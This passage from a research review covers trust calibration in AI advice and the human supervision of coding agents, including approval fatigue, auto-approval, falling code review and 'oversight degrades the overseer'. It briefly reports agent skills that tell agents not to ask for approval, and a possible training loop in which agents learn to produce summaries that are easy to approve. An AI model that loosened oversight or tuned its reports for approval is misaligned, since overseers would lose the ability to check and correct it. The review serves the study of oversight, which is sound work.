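Developers also train models on people's judgements of which answer is better. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study had more confidence in answers that were longer and sounded surer, whether or not the answers were right. If the people who rate answers react in the same way, training will make models wordier and more assertive without making them more accurate. This prediction is an inference from how readers behave, and other features of training may matter more.

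Asking a model to state a probability may not avoid the problem. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which stated confidence was less accurate than probabilities read from inside the model. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, for the probability that learners would get each step of a problem right. It overestimated their success by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 points when it had more context. Its estimates were almost unrelated to which steps the learners got right, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.10.

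GPT-4.1 nevertheless gave similar estimates each time the researchers repeated the request, with correlations of about 0.77 between runs. A model can be consistently wrong, so a user who asks twice and gets nearly the same number might trust it too much. The experiment tested predictions about learners, so it does not show how well GPT-4.1 or newer models judge their own answers.

### How much detail to show

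A display can give one score for a whole answer or mark individual sentences and words. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A reader who saw only that score would know to check the answer but not where to look. Marking the most doubtful claims would save time, but the reader might then assume that every unmarked claim is correct, just as operators assume that nothing is wrong when an alarm is silent.

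Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that the level of detail significantly affected how people checked a language model's output, partly by shifting them towards relying on the model and its uncertainty cues. People can therefore also trust an uncertainty display without checking it, even though it is meant to encourage checking.

Highlighting doubtful passages has also given disappointing results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of reducing over-reliance on language models. Highlighting affected reliance least and worsened people's opinion of the system. Benk and Sokol cite a 2026 paper by Victor Ojewale and colleagues on language models that support personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions. Its title, *More Is Not Better*, warns about visual uncertainty cues, and its subtitle describes trust calibration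 as fragile.

These experiments on AI advice mostly recorded a single session, but operators usually see a system's signals repeatedly. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) followed 51 people in four US cities who drove or delivered for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash. In September 2023 they received a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. They were to use it on seven days within two weeks, and 33 completed all seven.

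One version of the tool showed average earnings for each hour and for the week. Another replaced the weekly figure with one for each day. A third added a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of drivers' earnings. The last kept the range and changed the wording from what "you will earn" to what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average.

Drivers who saw earnings estimates as ranges trusted the tool more, although the researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by drawing attention to the tool's errors. Daily figures and the more cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they trusted it little. Trust also depended on whether the estimates seemed accurate. At the start, trust was about half a point higher on a five-point scale among drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated. This difference shrank over the following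 days.

A range may protect trust by showing drivers that some variation is normal. A driver who expects $25 and earns $18 may conclude that the tool was wrong, but $18 is unsurprising if the tool gave a range of $15 to $35. This helps when the range is sound, but a bad tool could also keep drivers' trust by giving ranges so wide that almost any result would fit. Every version in the study used the same estimates, so the results don't show whether drivers would have noticed bad estimates.

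The reliance results need some caution because the researchers counted a driver as no longer relying on the tool if the driver wanted to use it less or didn't complete the next day's survey. A driver who was too busy to complete the survey would therefore be counted the same way as one who had lost trust in the tool.

### The cost of too much doubt

A system that hedges constantly gives its users little reason to take any one hedge seriously. If every answer begins with "I'm not sure", the phrase works like a general notice that the system can make mistakes. Frequent hedging can also put people off. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants wanted to use the system less when it hedged in the first person on only half of its answers. One called it "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it".

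One way to avoid this is to warn only the operators who seem to need it. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada observe that many researchers have studied continuous transparency but few have studied how to detect poor calibration. They propose detecting it from the operator's behaviour, such as continuing to use a system after its performance has dropped. The NDIA slides turn their work into a guideline to present cues only when trust clearly needs correcting, and report that every kind of cue tested improved calibration compared with no cue.

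The icing display helped even though it was on all the time. Continuous information may be less of a problem in a cockpit than in a conversation, because a pilot can ignore a gauge until it matters, while a hedge at the start of every answer takes up the reader's time even when it isn't needed.

Declining to answer has a more direct drawback, because some of the withheld answers are right. If the imaginary system with 1,000 answers declined whenever its score was below 80 per cent, it would withhold 400 answers, 208 of them right, and the share of right answers among the rest would rise from 68.8 to 80 per cent. A cut-off of 90 per cent would raise that share to 85 per cent, but the system would withhold 600 answers, 348 of them right, and people who get no answer to three questions out of five may well stop asking.

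The best confidence cut-off for showing an answer depends on what users can do with a doubtful one. A programmer who can test a suggested line of code in a few seconds would probably want to see it even if it had only a 50 per cent chance of working. A patient who cannot check a suggested dose, and would be badly hurt by a wrong one, is better off with a refusal and a pharmacist's phone number. A developer who sets one cut-off for everybody will withhold too much from some users and too little from others. If the system shows a calibrated score instead, users can decide for themselves, but they still have to know how much harm a wrong answer would do.

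## Explanations, forced judgments and warnings

A confidence score can indicate that an answer may be wrong, but not where the mistake is. To get operators to look for it themselves, some systems explain the answer, require operators to think before seeing it, or warn those who seem to rely on the system too much.

Researchers usually judge these designs by how often people accept wrong advice. That rate falls when people get better at telling good advice from bad (discrimination), but also when they follow less advice overall, as with the general warning discussed earlier.

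### Explanations that persuade

Early studies often found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that this had happened only when the AI alone was more accurate than either the person alone or the two working together. In that situation, even a meaningless explanation can raise accuracy if it makes people accept more recommendations.

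They therefore ran experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations added nothing to the improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, so they increased reliance without improving discrimination. (One of the datasets was the set of law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed.)

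People may also use explanations less when the AI is wrong, which is when they need them most. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants reported using the AI's explanations 55.5 per cent of the time when it was right and 48.1 per cent when it was wrong. When they agreed with the AI, they often found its explanations useful as summaries of the evidence. Some caught mistakes by reading the explanations, which one participant said sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic". The researchers had expected explanations of the AI's uncertainty to help people decide when to disagree with it more than explanations of its verdict would, but the results did not show the expected difference.

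### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often choose to over-rely on AI because checking its output takes effort. An explanation will reduce over-reliance only if using it to find errors takes much less effort than doing the whole task. In terms of the checking rule given earlier, the explanation has to reduce the effort of a check.

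They tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which one was correct. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Invented numbers can illustrate the theory's prediction. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and an uncaught error is as bad as losing 100 seconds of work. Accepting every suggestion unchecked is then equivalent to losing an average of 20 seconds per maze. The other strategies catch every error but take time.

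| Strategy | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the suggestion unchecked | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Solve the maze alone | 5 | 60 |
| Check a highlighted path | 5 | 10 |
| Check a path written out in words | 15 | 50 |

On the easy maze, people should find the route themselves, and a highlighted path saves them no time. On the hard maze, accepting the suggestion takes the least time unless they have the highlighted path. Written directions take too long to be worth following. If the penalty for an uncaught error is 400 seconds instead, accepting suggestions unchecked loses an average of 80 seconds per maze, and even solving the hard maze alone becomes worthwhile.

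Across five studies with 731 online workers, behaviour mostly followed this pattern. The first study used easy, medium and hard mazes (10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares) and an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance on the hard mazes but made no clear difference on the easy or medium ones, although the researchers had predicted a reduction on the medium mazes too. The statistical estimate appears to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion on a hard maze were nearly six times as high without the highlighted path, although anything from about 2.4 to 16 times would fit the data.

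In the second study, the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right, up..."). People accepted more wrong suggestions with the list than with highlights, and about as many as with no explanation. The third study made errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion in that condition, but it had only 15 participants, who each saw three wrong suggestions, so a true acceptance rate of 6 or 7 per cent would still be plausible.

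In the fourth study, people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and over-reliance was lower at the higher rate. In the fifth, participants chose between doing a maze without an explanation for 100 credits and doing it with one for fewer credits. The price changed after each choice until the two options seemed about equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions.

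On the hard mazes, highlights appear to have helped participants tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. Their accuracy rose in an exploratory analysis, and simply following the AI less often would probably not have raised it on mazes that difficult.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond mazes. Anyone who follows a highlighted path through a maze can see whether it is valid. A coloured map showing which parts of a mole influenced a diagnosis doesn't allow the same check, so a reader can study it carefully and still not know whether the diagnosis is right. A quotation from a contract, with a link to the clause, is closer to the maze because the reader can compare the two in seconds.

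Vasconcelos and colleagues also began two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but they stopped both early because the effect did not appear to be large, and they do not report the results. They think the supposedly hard task was easy because people could skim even the five-paragraph version for keywords. They may be right, but a theory about effort is difficult to test if researchers decide how hard a task was after seeing the results. The prices in the fifth study are useful partly because they measure the value of an explanation separately from over-reliance.

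### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

The theory can explain Bansal and colleagues' result if their explanations took about as much effort to read as the law-school questions did. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of question with newer explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* and got a very different result.

The first study used visual puzzles in which a person works out the missing panel of a pattern. The 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. When students disagreed with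 the AI, they adopted its answer 82 per cent of the time if their initial confidence was at its lowest and 36 per cent if it was at its highest.

In the next two studies, different groups of 20 students received different kinds of help. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. "Recovery" means rejecting a wrong answer from the AI and finding the right one.

| Task and help | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
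|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions: explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law questions: explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law questions: probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

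The puzzle results are only weak evidence for replacing explanations with probabilities. Recovery was more than twice as high with probabilities, but it did not differ significantly across the four groups that had AI help (p = .055), and neither did agreement or accuracy. The probabilities and the explanations also came from different AI models, and the two groups solved different sets of puzzles. The AI's answer provided most of the benefit, as students without help got only 24.6 per cent right.

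If the difference in recovery is real, it may be because the display gave a probability for all eight options, so a student who doubted the AI's first choice could see its second. An explanation of the first choice doesn't show the student an alternative.

On the law questions, the language model's explanations helped students tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Students who saw an explanation agreed with more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than students who saw only the answer. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60 per cent, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. The paper reports identical test statistics for correcting wrong answers and for accuracy, so one of them may be a copying mistake, but the gap in accuracy is large.

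Several things could explain why explanations helped on one task and not the other. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal argument better than a pattern of shapes. The model was also newer (ChatGPT-5 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and the researchers asked it to comment on every answer choice, which may have helped students compare the choices. Its probabilities were less useful because it often gave wrong answers very high ones. The experiments changed all of these at once, so they cannot separate the causes. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no single kind of help works best for every task.

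### Making people think first

A designer can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, rather than making the answer easier to check. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions. The system might delay its advice, ask for the person's own answer first, or show the advice only on request. Asking for an answer first demands more than a delay, because a person can wait without thinking about the problem but has to do at least some of the work to enter an answer. After seeing the advice, they only need to decide whether to change it.

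*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, found that forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone. But according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing functions also made people less likely to follow correct advice. At least part of the effect therefore came from lower reliance overall. The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, described earlier, is consistent with this, since asking people for their own prediction first did not make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

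Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose people accept 70 per cent of wrong advice and 90 per cent of right advice, that forcing lowers these rates to 55 and 80 per cent, and that people who reject advice find the right answer half the time. Forcing then raises accuracy from 55 to about 56 per cent if half of the advice is wrong, but lowers it from 75 to about 73 per cent if only a quarter is wrong. An experiment with a lot of bad advice can therefore make forcing look more useful than it would be with a better system.

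Participants tended to perform best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. A hospital can require its staff to use such a system, but someone choosing between two chatbots will probably pick the one that answers immediately. A company that chooses designs by user satisfaction would also tend to remove forced judgments. Where they remain, users may learn to get around them by typing any first answer that lets them continue, much as they might click through an AI agent's approval prompt.

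Forcing also helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, more than it helped others. In Shaw and Nave's later experiments, such people were already less likely to adopt an AI's wrong answers, so forcing may do least for the people most likely to adopt them. Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for a similar difference with highlighted paths on hard mazes and found none, perhaps because a path through a wall is obvious even to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

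### Warning people who seem to trust too much

Forcing everyone to think about every answer wastes effort when the system is right. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested a more selective approach, showing a cue only to people whose behaviour suggested misplaced trust. In the online experiment, 116 people inspected roads for potholes using a simulated drone. They could use its automatic inspection, but the reliability of that inspection could change with the weather.

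The method infers trust from choices. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes over-trust as wrongly believing that the machine will do a task better than the person would, and under-trust as the reverse mistake. Suppose a person finds 80 per cent of potholes by hand, while the drone finds 95 per cent in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog. If they leave the inspection to the drone in fog, they are acting as if it were still better, so the system treats the choice as over-trust and shows a cue that prompts them to reconsider. It also shows a cue for under-trust if they inspect by hand in clear weather.

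A single choice is weak evidence of what a person believes. An operator who knows about the fog might still use automatic inspection one time in five to save effort. A detector that reacts every time would often interrupt this operator needlessly. If it waits for three automatic inspections in a row, the chance of a needless cue on any three foggy inspections falls to 0.8 per cent (0.2³). But by then, an operator who does overtrust the drone would have relied on it for three inspections in fog, where it misses half of the potholes.

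Okamura and Yamada compared four types of cue. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* reports that showing cues adaptively improved both trust and the team's performance. Because an adaptive cue appears only when the person's choice seems wrong, it can reduce reliance in fog without reducing it in clear weather. This improves discrimination, but the improvement comes from the system, and the operator may learn to respond to the cue without learning anything about fog. The operator would then be no safer when the cue fails to appear.

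A system can give such cues only if it has information about when it performs badly and roughly how well the person would do instead. This information is sometimes available. On the Royal Majesty, the receiver had marked its data as invalid while the autopilot was using them to steer, so a device that compared those two facts could have warned the officers. A language model may give no comparable sign when it invents a court case.

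A later method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, predicts how likely a person is to rely on the system with and without confidence information, then compares the two predictions to decide whether to show it. This could avoid interrupting operators who would have made a sensible choice anyway.

### A warning system that misjudged its users

*CRiDiT*, the testbed described earlier, applies the same idea to a chatbot. It issues a warning when the gap between its scores for the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness passes a threshold. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The user's score depends mostly on whether the user accepts each answer, and partly on ratings. The chatbot's score changes when an observer records a flaw or an improvement.

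Fifteen people tried it, five each on hiring, financial and legal tasks. A researcher secretly planted flaws and chose any extra instructions for the language model. The sessions produced 144 recorded steps, and the developers report three faults in their design.

The chatbot's score started at 0.925, the language model's result on a general benchmark called MMLU. The users' starting scores, based on a questionnaire, ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so the system classed all 15 people as trusting it too little before they had asked any questions. The standard message for such users includes the words "You can rely on it to improve efficiency". A system meant to prevent over-trust would therefore have encouraged people to trust it on tasks where nobody had yet measured its performance.

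The thresholds also failed to reflect risk. The developers set the lowest one, 0.06, for legal tasks so that the system would react to the smallest gaps there. But gaps were generally smaller in the legal sessions, and the system called for action on only 64 per cent of legal steps, compared with 82 per cent of financial steps and 69 per cent of hiring steps. Overall, it called for action on 103 of 144 steps (72 per cent), which is so often that the warning works much like a permanent notice.

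The third fault was the design's response to over-trust, which was to give users additional explanation. This narrowed the gap in only one of four cases, while correcting the answer narrowed it in all six cases where it was used. The developers propose using corrections for over-trust instead. However, a correction narrowed the gap by raising the chatbot's score, and in three of the six cases the user's trust rose too. Correcting an answer is worthwhile, but it doesn't help the user notice the next error.

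The order in which the scores changed caused another problem. The chatbot's score fell as soon as the observer recorded a flaw, before the user had seen the answer. In one legal session, a planted flaw cut the chatbot's score to 0.492 while the user's score stayed at 0.876, and the system recorded severe over-trust before the user had read the answer. After the user rated the answer, their score fell to 0.650.

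The warning itself, "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes," seems to have had little effect. When it appeared without an extra instruction to the model, users' trust scores stayed the same on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. This doesn't prove that everyone ignored the warning, because a user could have checked the answer more carefully without changing the score. The study also can't show whether discrimination improved, because the chatbot's score reflects an observer's judgement and not a count of right and wrong answers.

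### Three interventions on the same advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared several ways of presenting a language model's advice in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Participants answered law-school reasoning questions and estimated quantities from images. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the model's advice, and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer about relying on it, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit, so participants had to infer it from the rest of the text.

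The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. People seem to have lost the benefit of rejecting bad advice by also rejecting good advice, which suggests that the interventions mainly lowered reliance overall.

Every participant had to answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment measured what each intervention added to a forced judgement. A disclaimer might do more for someone who has not yet thought about the question, or it might do less because that person has no answer of their own to return to.

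The effort of checking may explain why the results were so much weaker than those with highlighted mazes. A disclaimer can persuade readers that an answer is more likely to be wrong, but checking the answer to a law-school question still takes about as long as solving it. Readers unwilling to do that can only trust all the advice less. Highlighting uncertain words narrows the search for errors but doesn't show whether those words are wrong.

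In some contexts, participants also became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice. That could cause further harm at work, where a person who feels sure of a decision is less likely to ask a colleague or reconsider it.

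## Supervising AI agents

The operator of an AI agent has to judge a whole series of actions, often from the agent's own summary, while a chatbot user has one answer to accept or reject. For example, an agent told to fix a bug may read thirty files, change six of them, install a library, run some tests and report that the job is done.

Small error rates add up over a long run. If an agent takes 40 steps and each has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, about 67 per cent of runs will be free of errors (0.99⁴⁰). A task can also begin with easy steps and reach one the agent handles badly at step 25, when the operator may be doing something else.

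In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Developers did much of this work before the agent started, when they set its permissions, agreed a plan with it and split the task into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the code, which took longer than reviewing their own because they hadn't written it. One developer who wanted to make a very small change, such as a font size, spent quite a bit of time working out how the code fitted together. When an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

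Some of the 17 interviewees saved effort by treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, but a plan that comes from the agent is not an independent check on its work. Others let agents run freely on prototypes but read every line of code meant for a larger system, which makes sense because an error in a prototype does little harm. Twelve of the interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, so the interviews don't show how common these practices are.

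### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

An operator can approve each step before the agent takes it, let the agent run and interrupt if something looks wrong, or wait and review the result. The best choice depends partly on how often the agent makes mistakes.

Suppose approving a step takes 15 seconds, reviewing a finished result takes six minutes, and both checks catch every error. A rejected step has to be redone, and a wrong result means restarting the whole run. The operator's average time for a 40-step task is then as follows.

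| Chance of an error at each step | Approving every step | Reviewing the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1% | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 3% | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

The two methods take equally long at an error rate of about 1.3 per cent, so a modest improvement in the agent or a slightly harder kind of task can change which one is better.

The table assumes that a second attempt can undo the first, but it can't undo deleting a database or emailing a customer. Approving such steps beforehand is worth the time even if the agent is very reliable. They seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through the company's public API were irreversible. At that rate, an operator who had to approve only irreversible actions would get about one request for every three 40-step runs.

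The table's figures also depend on operators paying attention to each request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop looking closely at what they are approving. If a tired operator catches only half of the errors in the 1 per cent case, the result will still be wrong 18 per cent of the time, even though the operator has spent ten minutes on approvals.

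Interrupting an agent takes less time than approving everything it does, but the operator has to notice that something is wrong. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Interrupting didn't always work either. One developer found that correcting an agent partway through didn't help, and restarted it with a better prompt instead.

### What experienced users do

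Anthropic's study shows how supervision varies with experience among users of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks before each action, but users can approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 did it in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops. The median lasted about 45 seconds.)

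Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions may only reflect a change in how objections are recorded. Users who are asked to approve each step can object by refusing, but once the agent stops asking, they have to interrupt it. Interruptions can therefore rise even if users object no more often than before.

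Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data on experience covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

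Users do not choose every permissive setting themselves. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examined skills, or reusable sets of instructions for agents. It found that instructions loosening human oversight spread mainly through a few widely copied skills, and that users seldom added such instructions to their own copies.

A researcher would have to know which turns went wrong to tell calibration from habit. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 of every 100 turns, and two users each interrupt 9. One stops 6 bad turns and 3 good ones, while the other stops 1 bad turn and 8 good ones. Their interruption rates are identical, but only the first user is responding to the agent's limits. Users also interrupt for many reasons besides errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came from users who found the agent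 slow, stuck or excessive. Some users stopped the agent because they already had enough help to continue alone.

People interrupted Claude Code more often on complex tasks, which is the best sign of calibration. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although nobody checked whether it stopped at the right moments. On the public interface, however, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent in complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

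Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users may have intervened less because they calibrated their trust to the agent's improvement, or because they had grown used to it.

### Twice the output and less review

On software teams, after a developer checks a change and submits it as a pull request, a colleague usually reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this second check at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

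The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI accounted for only about a 1.5-fold increase. They consider even that estimate uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. By the end of the period, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

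| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, about two-thirds more if the earlier percentages apply to early 2025. But on the same assumption, about nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review.

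Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat and found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But neither measure shows that review was still working. The merge rate depends on how strict reviewers are, so it can stay high if they become more lenient. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, and people notice and revert half of them, for a total of 20 reverts. If faults rise to 60 and people notice only a third, there will still be 20 reverts. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

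The flat revert rate also has more favourable explanations. Many of the earlier reviews may have caught little, in which case dropping them did little harm, or the automated reviewers may have caught the errors people used to catch. To find out, the company could have had people carefully review a random sample of the changes that no person had examined. The reviewers would need to be people because an AI reviewer built on a similar model to the one that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes.

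After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first review. These figures don't show that reviewers trusted AI-written code more than other code. Human review declined across the company as the number of changes grew, which suggests a shortage of reviewers more than misplaced trust, and a warning about AI errors would not give those reviewers more time.

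In open-source projects, human review similarly depends on who submits the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 224 organisations that develop AI software. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific contributors. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and later fell below 30 per cent.

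*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the pattern was reversed for changes made without AI. If contributors who own less of the code also know it less well, AI-assisted changes got the least review when the contributor was least able to check them.

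### Developers' beliefs about their own speed

An operator deciding which tasks to give an agent also needs to know how much time it saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) tested whether developers can judge this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, had 16 developers work on real tasks in their own projects and randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. The tools dated from February to June 2025.

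Tasks took developers 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but they believed it had saved them about a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. In ordinary work, developers rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so they have little chance to correct such a belief.

The slowdown finding is now out of date, and METR has had difficulty updating it. A second experiment began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the original developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero (from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

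These estimates are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. Suppose developers have ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15 per cent, but if developers hold back those three tasks, the experiment will find no saving. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

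Surveys cannot resolve the question either. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier misjudgement.

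Developers may be able to tell which tasks suit AI even if they overestimate its overall benefit. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12 per cent speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 per cent across all tasks. This difference comes from the same selective data, but if it is real, developers' beliefs had some resolution despite poor calibration.

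### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the way companies build and deploy agents makes people worse at supervising them.

One argument about supervising AI agents extends Bainbridge's irony of automation. Testing cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do, so a person has to assess its actions as it works. That person needs knowledge of the task, sustained attention and an understanding of what the agent is doing. But delegating the work gives people less practice at it, and novices may never acquire the skills. Approving a stream of mostly correct actions also encourages people to stop paying attention.

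Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system did well, but a tired operator may approve a confident, easily skimmed summary without examining it. If developers count that approval as success in training, later versions will produce more such summaries, which are even easier to approve without thought.

Their proposed remedies fall into six groups:

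- Adding friction, for example by asking operators to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Asking for fewer but better-chosen decisions, by letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together.
- Monitoring the quality of oversight. Signs of trouble include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and operators who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.
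- Training, including regular practice at the task without AI.
- Limiting fatigue through breaks, rotation and shifts.
- Giving the job to people who have the expertise, do not benefit from approving the work and are not judged on how much they let through.

One form of monitoring is to plant known errors, called canaries, in the agent's work and see whether the operator finds them. Unlike the data on interruptions, this would provide a record of which outputs were wrong. Measuring one person's performance would take many canaries, because an operator who finds 8 out of 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Planted errors might also improve attention by making failures more common, as varying reliability seemed to do in the 1993 flight simulation. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring operators is a form of workplace surveillance, and that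 people may learn to satisfy the measures without supervising any better.

The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Its evidence of declining skill comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' accounts of their own difficulties. Some of those accounts come from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and Passi co-wrote both papers. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop a potential one and ask for empirical research on how skills decline in different workplaces. Nobody has yet shown that their remedies together make people better at supervising agents over months of work. The evidence for some of the remedies, such as recording a view before seeing advice, comes from people judging single pieces of advice. Part of the benefit there came from following less advice of any kind.

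A study of declining skill would also have to rule out overload. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests with written comments fell, which could mean that reviewers had become worse at finding faults or that they had too many pull requests to review. If a reviewer with a lighter load finds as many planted errors as before, the reviewer has kept the skill and the company needs more reviewers. If not, unaided practice might help.

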